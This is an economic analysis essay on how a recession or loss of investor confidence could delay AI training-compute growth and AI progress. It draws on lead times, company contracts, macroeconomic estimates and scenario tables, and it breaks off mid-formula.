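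Short equipment lifetimes might help investment recover. A carrier with too much fibre in 2001 could go years without laying more, but an AI company with too many chips would have to start replacing them within a few years just to keep its capacity. Google's rebound in 2010 fits this pattern, since the company depreciated its equipment over two to five years, though its growing business would also explain the rebound.

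The buildings, power supply and cooling last much longer than the chips. Google depreciated its buildings over up to 25 years. A developer that could refill an empty data centre with new chips would pay about two-thirds of the price of a new facility. That saving would bring compute forward by about three months at growth of 5× a year, or five to six months at 2.5×. The saving would be smaller if newer chips needed more power or different cooling.

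The comparison with telecom depends more on demand than on how long the equipment lasts. Carriers' revenue peaked two years before their capex did, whereas AI revenue is still rising quickly across the industry, despite OpenAI's stall this autumn. On that measure, AI in late 2026 does not yet look like telecom in 2000. But internet traffic never stopped growing either, so growing demand does not rule out overbuilding. If AI companies built for demand to triple every year but demand only doubled, after three years they would have 3.4 times the capacity they needed.

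## Could AI companies keep scaling training while investment falls?

AI companies could probably keep enlarging their biggest training runs for about a year after investment stopped growing, and perhaps for two. Chips already on order would keep arriving. Companies could also move compute from experiments to training, take a larger share of the world's supply, or rent cheaply from owners who had built too much. But each of these buffers works only once, and a company short of cash might instead move compute from research to serving paying customers.

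### Projects already under way

A project's lead time is the time between committing money to it and having working compute. In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with the amount a company invests:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
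| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Because of these lead times, a short recession does its damage late. Suppose data centres take two years to build, and companies start only half as many as planned in 2027 but return to their original plans in 2028. If the world's compute stock would otherwise grow 2.5× a year, this happens:

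| Year | Projects started | Projects opening | Delay to compute stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Half | On trend | None |
| 2028 | On trend | On trend | None |
| 2029 | On trend | Half | 4.7 months |
| 2030 | On trend | On trend | 1.7 months |

The recession would have no visible effect in 2027 or 2028, and the resulting shortfall in 2029 might come during a strong economy.

Chip purchases are less certain than the buildings that will house them, because companies can order computer hardware much later than they start construction. Hardware makes up about two-thirds of a data centre's cost, and a company that ran short of money could finish the building but leave it half empty.

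Even so, working compute could keep growing for a while after chip sales stopped, because some hardware is always waiting to be installed. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. Installing the rest would have increased the working stock by a factor of 1.25 to 1.7. Contracts for future capacity could add to this growth. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If the whole industry took delivery of another year's growth, the factor would be about 2.5.

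Anthropic's own contracts give a similar figure. The company reported $895.4 billion of contractual obligations in November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Tom's Hardware calculates that five of its largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered, about 2.6 times what Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter. Anthropic can't easily cancel most of this. The main exception is its deal with SpaceX's AI business for Nvidia chips, which costs about $37 billion a year at full delivery. From early 2027, either side can end it on 90 days' notice.

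Signed projects can still fall through. In September 2026, Oracle invoked force majeure over a New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI. A force majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations when events outside its control stop it from meeting them. Environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had made it hard to secure power, as Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* suggests that growing political opposition to data centres might help AI companies escape commitments they no longer want.

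### Investing in steps

Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, which would slow compute growth even without a recession. Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but if the returns disappointed, they would have wasted hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Edelman and Ho think investors will instead pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what the models earn, then decide whether to continue. If three such steps took one, two and three years, a thousandfold increase would take six years, compared with three years if each step took one.

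When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. AI companies also have reason to be careful. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy if it bought too much compute and demand fell short.

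Edelman and Ho also give reasons why they might be wrong. Better benchmarks could let investors predict, before a model's release, what it will earn. Builders can sometimes work much faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money. And the increase in lead time for each tenfold step might be only half as large as Edelman and Ho think.

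So far, the slowdown has not appeared in OpenAI's spending. Edelman and Ho started from growth of 2.2× a year, based on compute spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it doesn't fully test the argument, because the extra delays accumulate as projects get bigger and most of the effect would come at scales that no company has reached.

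The contracts AI companies have signed also fit the theory only partly. Anthropic has committed to far more compute than its current revenue could pay for, rather than waiting for returns first. But it receives the compute in stages. When Anthropic announced a deal for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, it expected a large batch of Trainium2 chips in the second quarter of 2026 and Trainium3 chips later that year. The whole commitment runs for ten years.

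If investors do proceed in steps, a recession that begins just after they approve a tenfold expansion might do little harm, but one that begins just before the approval could postpone that expansion and every later one until investors regain confidence.

### Moving compute from experiments to training

A company whose total compute has stopped growing can still give a larger share of it to its largest training run. Final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, so the company had plenty of other compute it could have shifted to them.

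Edelman and Ho think that shifting more research compute to training could sustain 5× annual growth in training compute for one or two years. If total compute grew only 2.2× a year, the share going to training would have to rise 2.3-fold in one year or 5.2-fold in two. Starting from OpenAI's 9.6%, it would reach 22% of research compute after one year and 50% after two. Reaching 22% is realistic, since MiniMax was already using about that share for training. Reaching 50% would be much harder, because researchers need smaller experiments to decide how to train the large model. If total compute did not grow at all, the same shift would sustain 5× growth for only six to twelve months.

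Taking compute from customers would add much less. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers and 7% on free users, according to Tom's Hardware. Training, research and internal use took the other 66% or more, up from about 52% a year earlier. Cutting off every user would have increased the compute for those uses by at most about half and lost Anthropic all its revenue. Training when customers use the models less costs little, and Axios reports that Anthropic already schedules its training around peak hours.

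Some computers are also unsuitable for a very large training run, which works best on many similar chips with fast connections between them. xAI's Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 GPUs of different types. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) reports that xAI could not use the site to train Grok, so the company leased it to Anthropic for inference. Anthropic's compute is spread across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it would probably struggle to use all of it in one run.

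### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

Frontier developers could also scale training by taking compute from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about another third, but Epoch AI guesses that only around half of it went to their frontier AI work. The rest ran cloud services for other companies and the systems that choose advertisements and videos. Smaller AI developers and users of open-weight models probably account for much of the world's remaining AI compute.

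The leading companies have probably used some of this room since then. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their computing power about 4× in 2026, while world capacity grew 2.6× in the year to November. If xAI kept up with them, the three companies would now use 31% to 46% of the total. Long-term contracts and the needs of Google and Meta would limit how far that share could rise. If the limit were 60%, which is a guess, the three companies' compute could grow another 1.3× to 1.9×.

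The largest training run could keep growing even if the industry as a whole were struggling, because only one company has to carry it out. SpaceX and Anthropic train competing models, but SpaceX's May agreements with Anthropic, which Willison quotes, gave Anthropic access to capacity across both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. If one developer ran out of money, a rival could take over some of its computers within months. Fewer companies might then come close to the size of the largest run.

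The rival would still need money to pay for them, however, so Google would be better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Cheap compute after a bust

An AI bust would leave many working chips with owners who could no longer use them profitably. These owners would do better to rent the chips out cheaply than to leave them idle, as long as the rent covered electricity and other running costs. A year's electricity costs less than 3% of what it costs to build and equip the data centre, so rents could fall a long way.

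An early hint of this came in November 2026, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of AI computing capacity. An executive at an inference company said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced servers had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. SpaceX's quoted prices for Nvidia's Blackwell chips fell about 30%. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some AI companies were trying to find others to take over capacity they had already agreed to rent. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026) repeats some of these findings.

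Other evidence suggests a much smaller fall. SemiAnalysis found that rents for two of Nvidia's newest products fell 10% in November (TradingCenter.it, *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*). An index of rents for the older H100 rose over the year, according to the Greek news site ot.gr. 聯合新聞網 reports that several companies that track rents told TechCrunch rents had stayed fairly stable, though their data come mostly from smaller cloud companies rather than hyperscalers. There may be spare chips in some places and shortages in others.

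Frontier developers may benefit least from the cheapest chips. Elon Musk says prices are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising significantly for large clusters with good networks. Musk sells such clusters, so he has an interest in saying this, but it fits what happened at Colossus 1. A developer could still benefit indirectly by moving customer workloads and small experiments to the cheap chips and keeping its best clusters for training.

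If rental prices fell 40%, a company with no long contracts could rent 1.7 times as much compute for the same money. Anthropic would gain less because it has already agreed to pay for most of its future compute. The SpaceX contract accounts for about 36% of the yearly cost of the five large deals. If Anthropic replaced only that contract, at prices 40% lower, the same total budget would buy roughly 1.2 times as much compute.

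### Why a company might cut training first

All this assumes that a company in financial trouble would protect its largest training run. It might instead protect its revenue by prioritizing inference, which customers pay for immediately, whereas a new model earns nothing until its release.

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving costs. It also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had. If it had moved a tenth of its $5.9 billion research compute to those customers, it could have served about a quarter more demand. At the same revenue per dollar, this would have brought in another $4 billion over the six months. The real gain would probably have been smaller, since the keenest customers were already paying, but a company short of cash would still have a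 strong reason to move compute from research to customers.

Shifting compute from research to paying customers could noticeably slow research. If Anthropic raised customers' share of its compute from 27% to 50% and took all of the increase from research, research compute would fall by a factor of about 1.5. That would delay training by about three months at 5× annual growth, or longer if the company cut its largest runs more than its experiments.

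OpenAI has had even more spending it could cut. It spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025 (Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*), equal to 92% of its operating loss. It has already dropped some projects, including its video model Sora, to focus on products for developers and businesses. It could also postpone much of its planned spending. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that training accounted for nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion the company expected to spend on training and running models through 2030.

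Strong demand made this choice more tempting for much of 2026. Anthropic limited use at peak hours in the spring, and OpenAI responded by offering to double its limits. By autumn, demand looked less certain. AI use was still rising quickly, but token prices (what customers pay for the text a model reads and writes) had fallen so far that spending slowed sharply. According to ot.gr, Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Axios that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

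If customers cut back along with investors, extra inference capacity earns little, so a company gives up little revenue by using it for training. Training is therefore most at risk when investors withdraw but customers keep buying.

Cutting training also puts revenue at risk. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The best freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the frontier, so if a company stopped improving its models, customers could soon get similar ones elsewhere for much less. The 80% figure probably overstates the danger, because many customers who switch to a new Claude model would have kept paying for the old one. If every developer cut training together, none would fall behind the others, but no company could be sure that its rivals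 would make the same cuts.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looks likely to face this choice immediately. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, before its stock-market listing brought in more. OpenAI is under more pressure because it is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). At that rate, its roughly $130 billion in savings would last about three years, or less if its revenue fell.

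### Why each buffer works only once

The buffers raise the level of compute available for training but not its growth rate. The table converts each buffer into months of normal growth, assuming training compute would otherwise grow 5× a year.

| Buffer | Compute multiplied by | Growth it replaces | What uses it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects under way | 1.25 to 2.5 | 2 to 7 months | The last funded project opens |
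| Moving compute from experiments | 2.3 to 5.2 | 6 to 12 months | Researchers have too little left for experiments |
| Larger share of world compute | 1.3 to 1.9 | 2 to 5 months | Other users will not give up more |
| Cheap capacity | 1.2 to 1.7 | 1 to 4 months | Rents stop falling and the chips age |

The first three together replace 10 to 24 months of growth. Renting cheap capacity from failed companies would add little to that total, because it is one way of taking a larger share of the world's compute, which the total already includes. The upper end would require everything to go well at once, so a year is a safer estimate than two.

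In the telecom-style bust, in which AI capex halves over three years, training compute falls 2.7 years behind by 2029 if training budgets follow capex. Companies could reduce that delay to 1.25 to 2 years by moving compute from experiments to training and taking a larger share of the world's compute supply. But they could not make the same moves again if the slump continued until 2032. Training compute would then be 3.4 to 4.1 years behind, compared with 4.8 years if training budgets followed capex.

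Companies might also have to reverse some of these moves. A developer that had cut compute for experiments to make room for one large run would want to restore it once money returned, so its training compute would grow more slowly than its total compute for the first year or two of the recovery. Low rents also slow later growth, because they discourage companies from building data centres that would otherwise open in two or three years.

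## What kind of downturn would slow compute growth for years?

A general recession would probably delay growth in training compute by less than a year if demand for AI held up. A delay of two years or more would require AI spending to stay flat or fall for a long time, most likely because investors had stopped believing AI would pay for itself. Such a bust would weaken the wider economy, though probably not enough to cause an American recession on its own. If AI spending is already close to a ceiling, even a long slump might make little difference to how much compute developers have in the 2030s.

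### Three kinds of downturn

If training compute would otherwise grow 5× a year, a spending freeze delays it by about nine months for each year the freeze lasts. A freeze must therefore last 16 months to cause a one-year delay and 32 months to cause a two-year delay. Deep cuts cause delay faster than a freeze does, and halving spending for two years causes almost as much delay as freezing it for 32 months.

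The table shows how three kinds of downturn would probably differ.

| | General recession, AI demand intact | Loss of confidence in AI | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending | Flat for about a year | Falls for about two years | Halves over about three years |
| AI revenue | Grows more slowly | Stalls, or grows far less than investors expected | Falls |
| Credit | Expensive for everyone, unavailable to weak borrowers | Unavailable to many AI companies, available to others | Unavailable to nearly all AI companies at once |
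| Rivals with cash | Keep building | Cut back if they share the doubts | Cut back to protect their main businesses |
| Government help | Lower interest rates and public spending help | Little help unless it goes directly to AI | Softens the recession but may not revive AI investment |

Most American recessions since the Second World War have lasted less than a year, and the longest lasted 18 months. An ordinary recession is therefore too short to cause a two-year delay unless AI spending stays low after the economy recovers. The 2001 recession lasted only eight months, and the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year, but telecom investment stayed low after the recession ended.

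A loss of confidence would slow compute growth for years only if it affected the whole industry. If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, Anthropic gains the revenue and a reason to build more compute. But if investors doubt that any developer can earn back its costs, even companies with plenty of cash may cut their spending, as Google did in 2009.

Governments may also have less money to spend than in recent crises. In a World Economic Forum survey reported in IT-Online's *Chief economists expect global economy to stabilise* (2026), 69% of chief economists named government support as a main source of the world economy's resilience since 2020. Only 28% expected it to play that role in the next 12 months. A government might still pay for AI computing on national-security grounds, but replacing private investment would take more than $700 billion a year.

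### How much American growth comes from AI?

A loss of confidence in AI could cause a general recession if enough of the economy depended on AI spending. Reported figures for AI's share of American growth in 2026 include 37% and 67%. Portfolio's *Ez most a húsz legnagyobb kérdés 2027-re, melyekre mindenki keresi a választ* (2026) attributes the lower figure to the Dutch bank ING, which compares it with 16% to 18% for computer investment between 1998 and 2000.

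These shares depend heavily on how fast the rest of the economy grows. If AI investment adds 0.8 percentage points to growth, it accounts for a little over a third of the total when the economy grows 2.2%, but two-thirds when it grows 1.2%. Estimates also differ in what they count as AI, and some include all software.

Imported hardware makes an even bigger difference. Suppose an American company imports a server for $1 million. Statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for the import, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Counting the investment but ignoring the import makes the economy look much more dependent on AI than it is.

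Estimates of AI's share of growth in 2025 range from zero to 92%, mostly because economists treated imports differently, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. FXStreet's *US GDP* reports that TD Securities, an investment bank, found that AI contributed almost nothing to GDP growth that year after subtracting imports, but probably supported 87% of the growth in fixed investment.

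The same was true in the third quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. A share of 37%, let alone 67%, is hard to reconcile with this finding unless it excludes most of the imports.

The figure that subtracts imports is more useful for judging the risk of an American recession. If AI companies stopped buying foreign servers, American investment would fall, but so would imports, and most of the lost production would be in Asia.

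### Could an AI bust cause a recession?

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman made the most detailed recent estimate of how much the AI boom has raised GDP. He used a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He estimated that spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and assumed that imports supplied three-quarters of the excess. In the model, this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Adding the boom in AI shares, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, doubled the effect to 0.6%.

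If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, economic growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would not be a recession. Furman cautions that this is the result of one model, and a model based on decades of mostly ordinary years may underestimate the effects of a panic.

Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank in Washington, calculates a larger effect from share prices. In EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, he supposes that the market's price-earnings ratio (share prices divided by company profits) falls from 40 to 30 because prices drop by a quarter:

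1. American households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they lose $10 trillion.
2. They spend about 2 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose.
3. Consumption therefore falls by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP.

Bivens doubts that AI spending alone kept the United States out of recession in 2025. In the first half of that year, the kinds of investment that AI might have boosted added only about 0.35 percentage points more to growth than usual, before subtracting imports. But he estimates, rounding up generously, that this extra investment and the effect of high share prices together came close to 1% of GDP. Losing both at once could bring an already weak economy close to recession.

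In October 2025, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics modelled two scenarios for a technology slump (reported in Pringle, 2025, *America is ‘flirting with recession’ if tech investment slows*). In the first, investment slows and share prices fall mainly in the United States. American growth drops to 0.8% in 2026, and world growth drops to 2%, from a forecast 2.5%. In the second, shares also fall sharply in other countries for several quarters, and world growth drops to 1.7%.

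The investment firm Schroders is more pessimistic about the United States. In its "AI Bust" scenario, described by Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, technology companies fail to make money from AI and cut their investment for two years. Share prices fall, unemployment rises and the country enters a mild recession. Lower interest rates and some government stimulus then help the economy start to recover in late 2028.

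| Estimate | What goes wrong | Effect on the United States | Recession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | Extra AI investment and AI share gains disappear | Growth 0.5 points lower, then 0.25 | No |
| Pringle, on Oxford Economics' first scenario | Technology investment slows and shares fall | Growth of 0.8% in 2026 | Nearly |
| EPI | Share prices fall by a quarter and extra AI investment disappears | Loss of almost 1% of GDP | Possibly, if the economy is already weak |
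| Firstlinks, on Schroders' scenario | AI investment falls for two years | Mild downturn, then recovery | Yes |

Together these estimates suggest that a bust would hurt the economy but would cause a deep recession only if combined with another shock, such as an oil shock or a banking crisis. Lower interest rates would offset some of the damage. Furman notes that the Federal Reserve considers the economy to be at full employment, with inflation above its target. In those conditions, AI spending pushes interest rates up and holds back activities such as house-building, which could recover if AI spending fell.

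Household finances are a reason for more concern. Americans' direct and indirect shareholdings were worth about 250% of their yearly disposable income in 2025, up from 180% in 2000, according to Oxford Economics. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in January 2026 that American shares were overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com boom. But the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) warns that a fall in technology shares could substantially harm world growth, partly because so few companies have driven the market's rise.

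Credit could make the damage much worse. Bivens found little sign of dangerous borrowing in economy-wide data and noted that companies still paid for most AI investment from profits. Since then, most of the largest hyperscalers have begun to spend more cash than they bring in. If AI borrowers defaulted and lenders then cut off healthy companies too, a loss of confidence in AI could become a general credit crisis.

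A mild recession would do little extra damage to compute growth, because advertising and shopping would shrink only slightly and hyperscalers would keep most of their income. The harm to chip suppliers might last longer. In Oxford Economics' second scenario, GDP in Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and Vietnam is at least 1.5% lower by 2027 than it would otherwise have been. If suppliers there cancelled new factories, developers would struggle to find enough chips once their funding recovered.

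### How long could confidence last?

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that the boom cannot last. His April 2026 paper, *Russell's Teapot*, lists four warning signs: AI companies running short of cash, a price war, trouble in private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks), and weak growth combined with high inflation. But he thinks the boom would fail even without them, because AI will raise productivity too little to justify the investment. He cites a survey of 6,000 firms in which about 80% of those using generative AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity in three years.

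Some of his warnings have held up. Token prices have fallen sharply, Treasury yields have passed 5%, and OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. Federal Reserve economists also find little effect on productivity so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They completed most of their analysis in June.

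Storm's timing looks wrong, however. He wrote that the bubble was about to pop, but eight months later AI investment is still rising quickly. He also based his doubts about what AI can do on models that developers have since replaced with much better ones.

Productivity growth also doesn't reliably predict whether investment will continue. Bivens points out that AI companies could earn disappointing profits even if AI made the economy much more productive, since competition might pass most of the gains to customers. AI companies can also increase their revenue without making the economy more productive, by taking business from other software firms. Investors will care mainly about whether revenue grows fast enough to cover the cost of short-lived chips.

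ING expects AI's contribution to economic growth to plateau in 2027, but it doesn't forecast a bust and still expects AI investment to rise in dollars. Taiwanese chip makers have sold their capacity a year and a half ahead, and ING expects supply to stay tight until 2028. The bank suggests watching for shorter waiting times for hardware, cancelled or postponed projects, and lower spending plans as early signs of trouble.

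Even this fairly comfortable forecast could mean slower compute growth. The four largest hyperscalers will spend up to $350 billion more in 2026 than they did in 2025. If they add another $350 billion every year, AI's direct contribution to growth stays roughly level, but spending grows more slowly in percentage terms:

| Year | Capex | Growth in spending | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
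| 2026 | $760 billion | 85% | 2.8× |
| 2027 | $1.11 trillion | 46% | 2.2× |
| 2028 | $1.46 trillion | 32% | 2.0× |
| 2029 | $1.81 trillion | 24% | 1.8× |

Even without a downturn, purchases of computing power by 2029 would be almost a year behind where they would be if they kept growing at 2026's rate.

Epoch AI has argued for extending current trends to 2030 because they have been steady for years, and because AI revenue would justify the investment needed to continue them if it kept growing at its recent pace. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in 2026 supports that view. But the Epoch AI researchers who studied lead times expect compute growth to slow soon.

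A fall in share prices would not necessarily slow compute growth, either. Benjamin Todd argues that AI shares could crash without investment falling much, because hyperscalers' revenue tends to depend little on the business cycle. In October, Alphabet promised to spend more even as its shares fell, which fits his view. But Todd thinks this is less likely than he used to, because companies now borrow more to pay for compute and their capital spending is larger relative to their revenue. He agrees that AI progress would slow a lot if investment fell significantly and stayed low.

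### A ceiling on spending

Vladimir Nesov argues that growth will slow even without a loss of confidence, because nobody can keep multiplying what they spend on a training system. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he starts with a system of 100,000 H100 chips, which cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024. He estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22 billion to $28 billion to build by 2026. At that rate, about 2.35× a year, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

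Nesov considers the 2028 system borderline plausible. It would cost about $200 billion, including perhaps $60 billion for new buildings, power and cooling. He thinks nobody will pay for the 2030 system unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. He therefore expects spending to level off between 2027 and 2029, after which compute would grow only about 1.4× a year.

One reader of his post proposed calculating the limit from chip production instead. AI used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity at the time, so chip makers could increase AI production quickly by moving capacity from other products. After that, growth would depend on new factories. The reader guessed that production would then grow 1.3× a year and chip efficiency 1.2×, or 1.56× together. That is faster than Nesov's 1.4× but far below 5×.

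Spending in 2026 suggests that an AI developer could afford a $200 billion system, but with difficulty. Amazon alone plans $220 billion of capital spending this year. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, though only part of it will be available for training. If a little over a quarter went into one system, OpenAI could pay for one close to Nesov's $200 billion. The system might be somewhat smaller, because the $750 billion also covers suppliers' profits and running costs.

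A $770 billion system looks much harder. It would cost as much as the four largest hyperscalers are spending on everything in 2026, and its owner would also need computers for experiments and customers. But companies share costs with landlords, lenders and chip suppliers, so a developer's own cash doesn't set the limit. Nesov's ceiling is best understood as a range that rises with AI revenue.

His later projections already allow for a higher one. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates how much electrical power and compute one leading company will use to pretrain its largest model:

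| Year of model | Power for pretraining | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Growth from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 gigawatts | 1.3 × 10^27 | |
| 2027 | 1 gigawatt | 6 × 10^27 | 4.6× |
| 2028 | 3 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 | 3.3× |
| 2029 | 5 gigawatts | 8 × 10^28 | 4.0× |
| 2030 | 7 gigawatts | 1 × 10^29 | 1.3× |
| 2031 | 11 gigawatts | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.2× |

Compute grows almost 4× a year until 2029 and then about 1.7× a year. A five-gigawatt system for $200 billion implies a cost of roughly $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 2031 system would cost about $440 billion. The slowdown comes at about the same time as in his earlier post but is milder. These figures rest on many assumptions about future chips and how companies will use them.

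Hyperscaler capex has been growing about 70% a year. At that rate, it would rise from $770 billion in 2026 to $2.2 trillion in 2028, about 7% of today's American GDP. British railway investment peaked at a similar share of Britain's economy in 1847. By 2030, capex would reach $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of today's American GDP. The comparison with American GDP exaggerates the burden because hyperscalers build and earn money all over the world, but growth of 70% a year could hardly last until 2030 unless AI made the economy much larger.

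### Why a ceiling makes a recession matter less

If spending is about to reach a ceiling, a recession mainly delays its arrival there. Suppose training compute would grow 3.55× a year until spending reached its ceiling at the end of 2028, and 1.4× a year after that. If a recession froze spending throughout 2027 and 2028, and spending then resumed its old growth rate, it would reach the same ceiling at the end of 2030.

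| End of year | Compute without recession (2026 = 1) | Compute with recession | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 9 months |
| 2028 | 12.6 | 2.0 | 18 months |
| 2029 | 17.6 | 7.0 | 18 months |
| 2030 | 24.7 | 24.7 | None |

At the end of 2030, developers spend the same amount on the same generation of chips in both cases, so they have the same compute. Before then, the recession delays the compute levels planned for 2027 to 2029 by up to 18 months. Without a ceiling, the 18-month delay would have remained after growth recovered.

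This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the recession doesn't slow improvements in chips. If chip designers cut research or manufacturers cancel factories, developers will have worse or more expensive chips in 2030 than they would have had otherwise.

The second is that the recession leaves the ceiling where it was. A bust that made investors distrust AI could lower it permanently. If the ceiling fell by half, compute would stay about two years behind where it would otherwise have been for as long as it grew only 1.4× a year. A loss of confidence therefore threatens compute growth more than an ordinary recession does, even when growth is about to slow anyway.

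### Five scenarios

The following estimates assume no ceiling. They also assume that training compute would otherwise grow 5× a year, that training budgets change by the same percentage as total AI spending, and that price-performance improves 1.49× a year. In the first four scenarios, growth returns to its old rate afterwards.

| Scenario | AI spending | Duration | Delay to training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
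| Credit squeeze, AI demand intact | 14% below plan | 1 year | 1 month |
| General recession, AI demand intact | Flat | 1 year | 9 months |
| Loss of confidence in AI | Falls 25% and stays there | 2 years | 20 months |
| Loss of confidence and recession | Halves gradually, as telecom spending did | 3 years | 2.7 years |
| Lasting loss of confidence | Halves at once and never recovers | 5 years so far | 4.2 years and growing |

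The third scenario combines a fall about as deep as the 2001 fall in American business spending on computers with the two-year duration that Schroders assumes. In the fifth scenario, the delay keeps growing by nine months a year.

Developers' one-off buffers could offset perhaps a year of any of these delays. That might almost completely hide the effect of a one-year recession on the largest training runs, but most of the delay in the last two scenarios would remain. Late 2026 looks most like the start of the first scenario, because borrowing has become more expensive but most of the largest builders still plan to spend more.

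## How much would slower compute growth slow AI progress?

Slower compute growth would slow AI progress, but the size of the effect depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without growing amounts of compute. If they can't, a one-year delay in compute would set AI capabilities back by about a year. If algorithms would keep improving at their usual pace, the setback would be about seven months. AI systems have recently begun to speed up AI research, which could shorten the delay further, but they did so while compute was growing fast, and nobody knows how much they would help in a slump.

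### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because models are more reliable on shorter tasks.

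Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that 50% horizons for software tasks rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks.

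### How compute affects capability twice

Whitfill and colleagues start from two steady trends. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3× a year, and OpenAI's research and development compute grew at a similar rate. Their model connects the two in four steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same capability.
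2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. New ideas may get harder to find, so experiments must keep growing for efficiency to keep rising at a steady rate.
3. Training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's R&D compute, so both grow at the same rate as the total.
4. Each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage.

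Together, these steps give:

**growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R&D compute**

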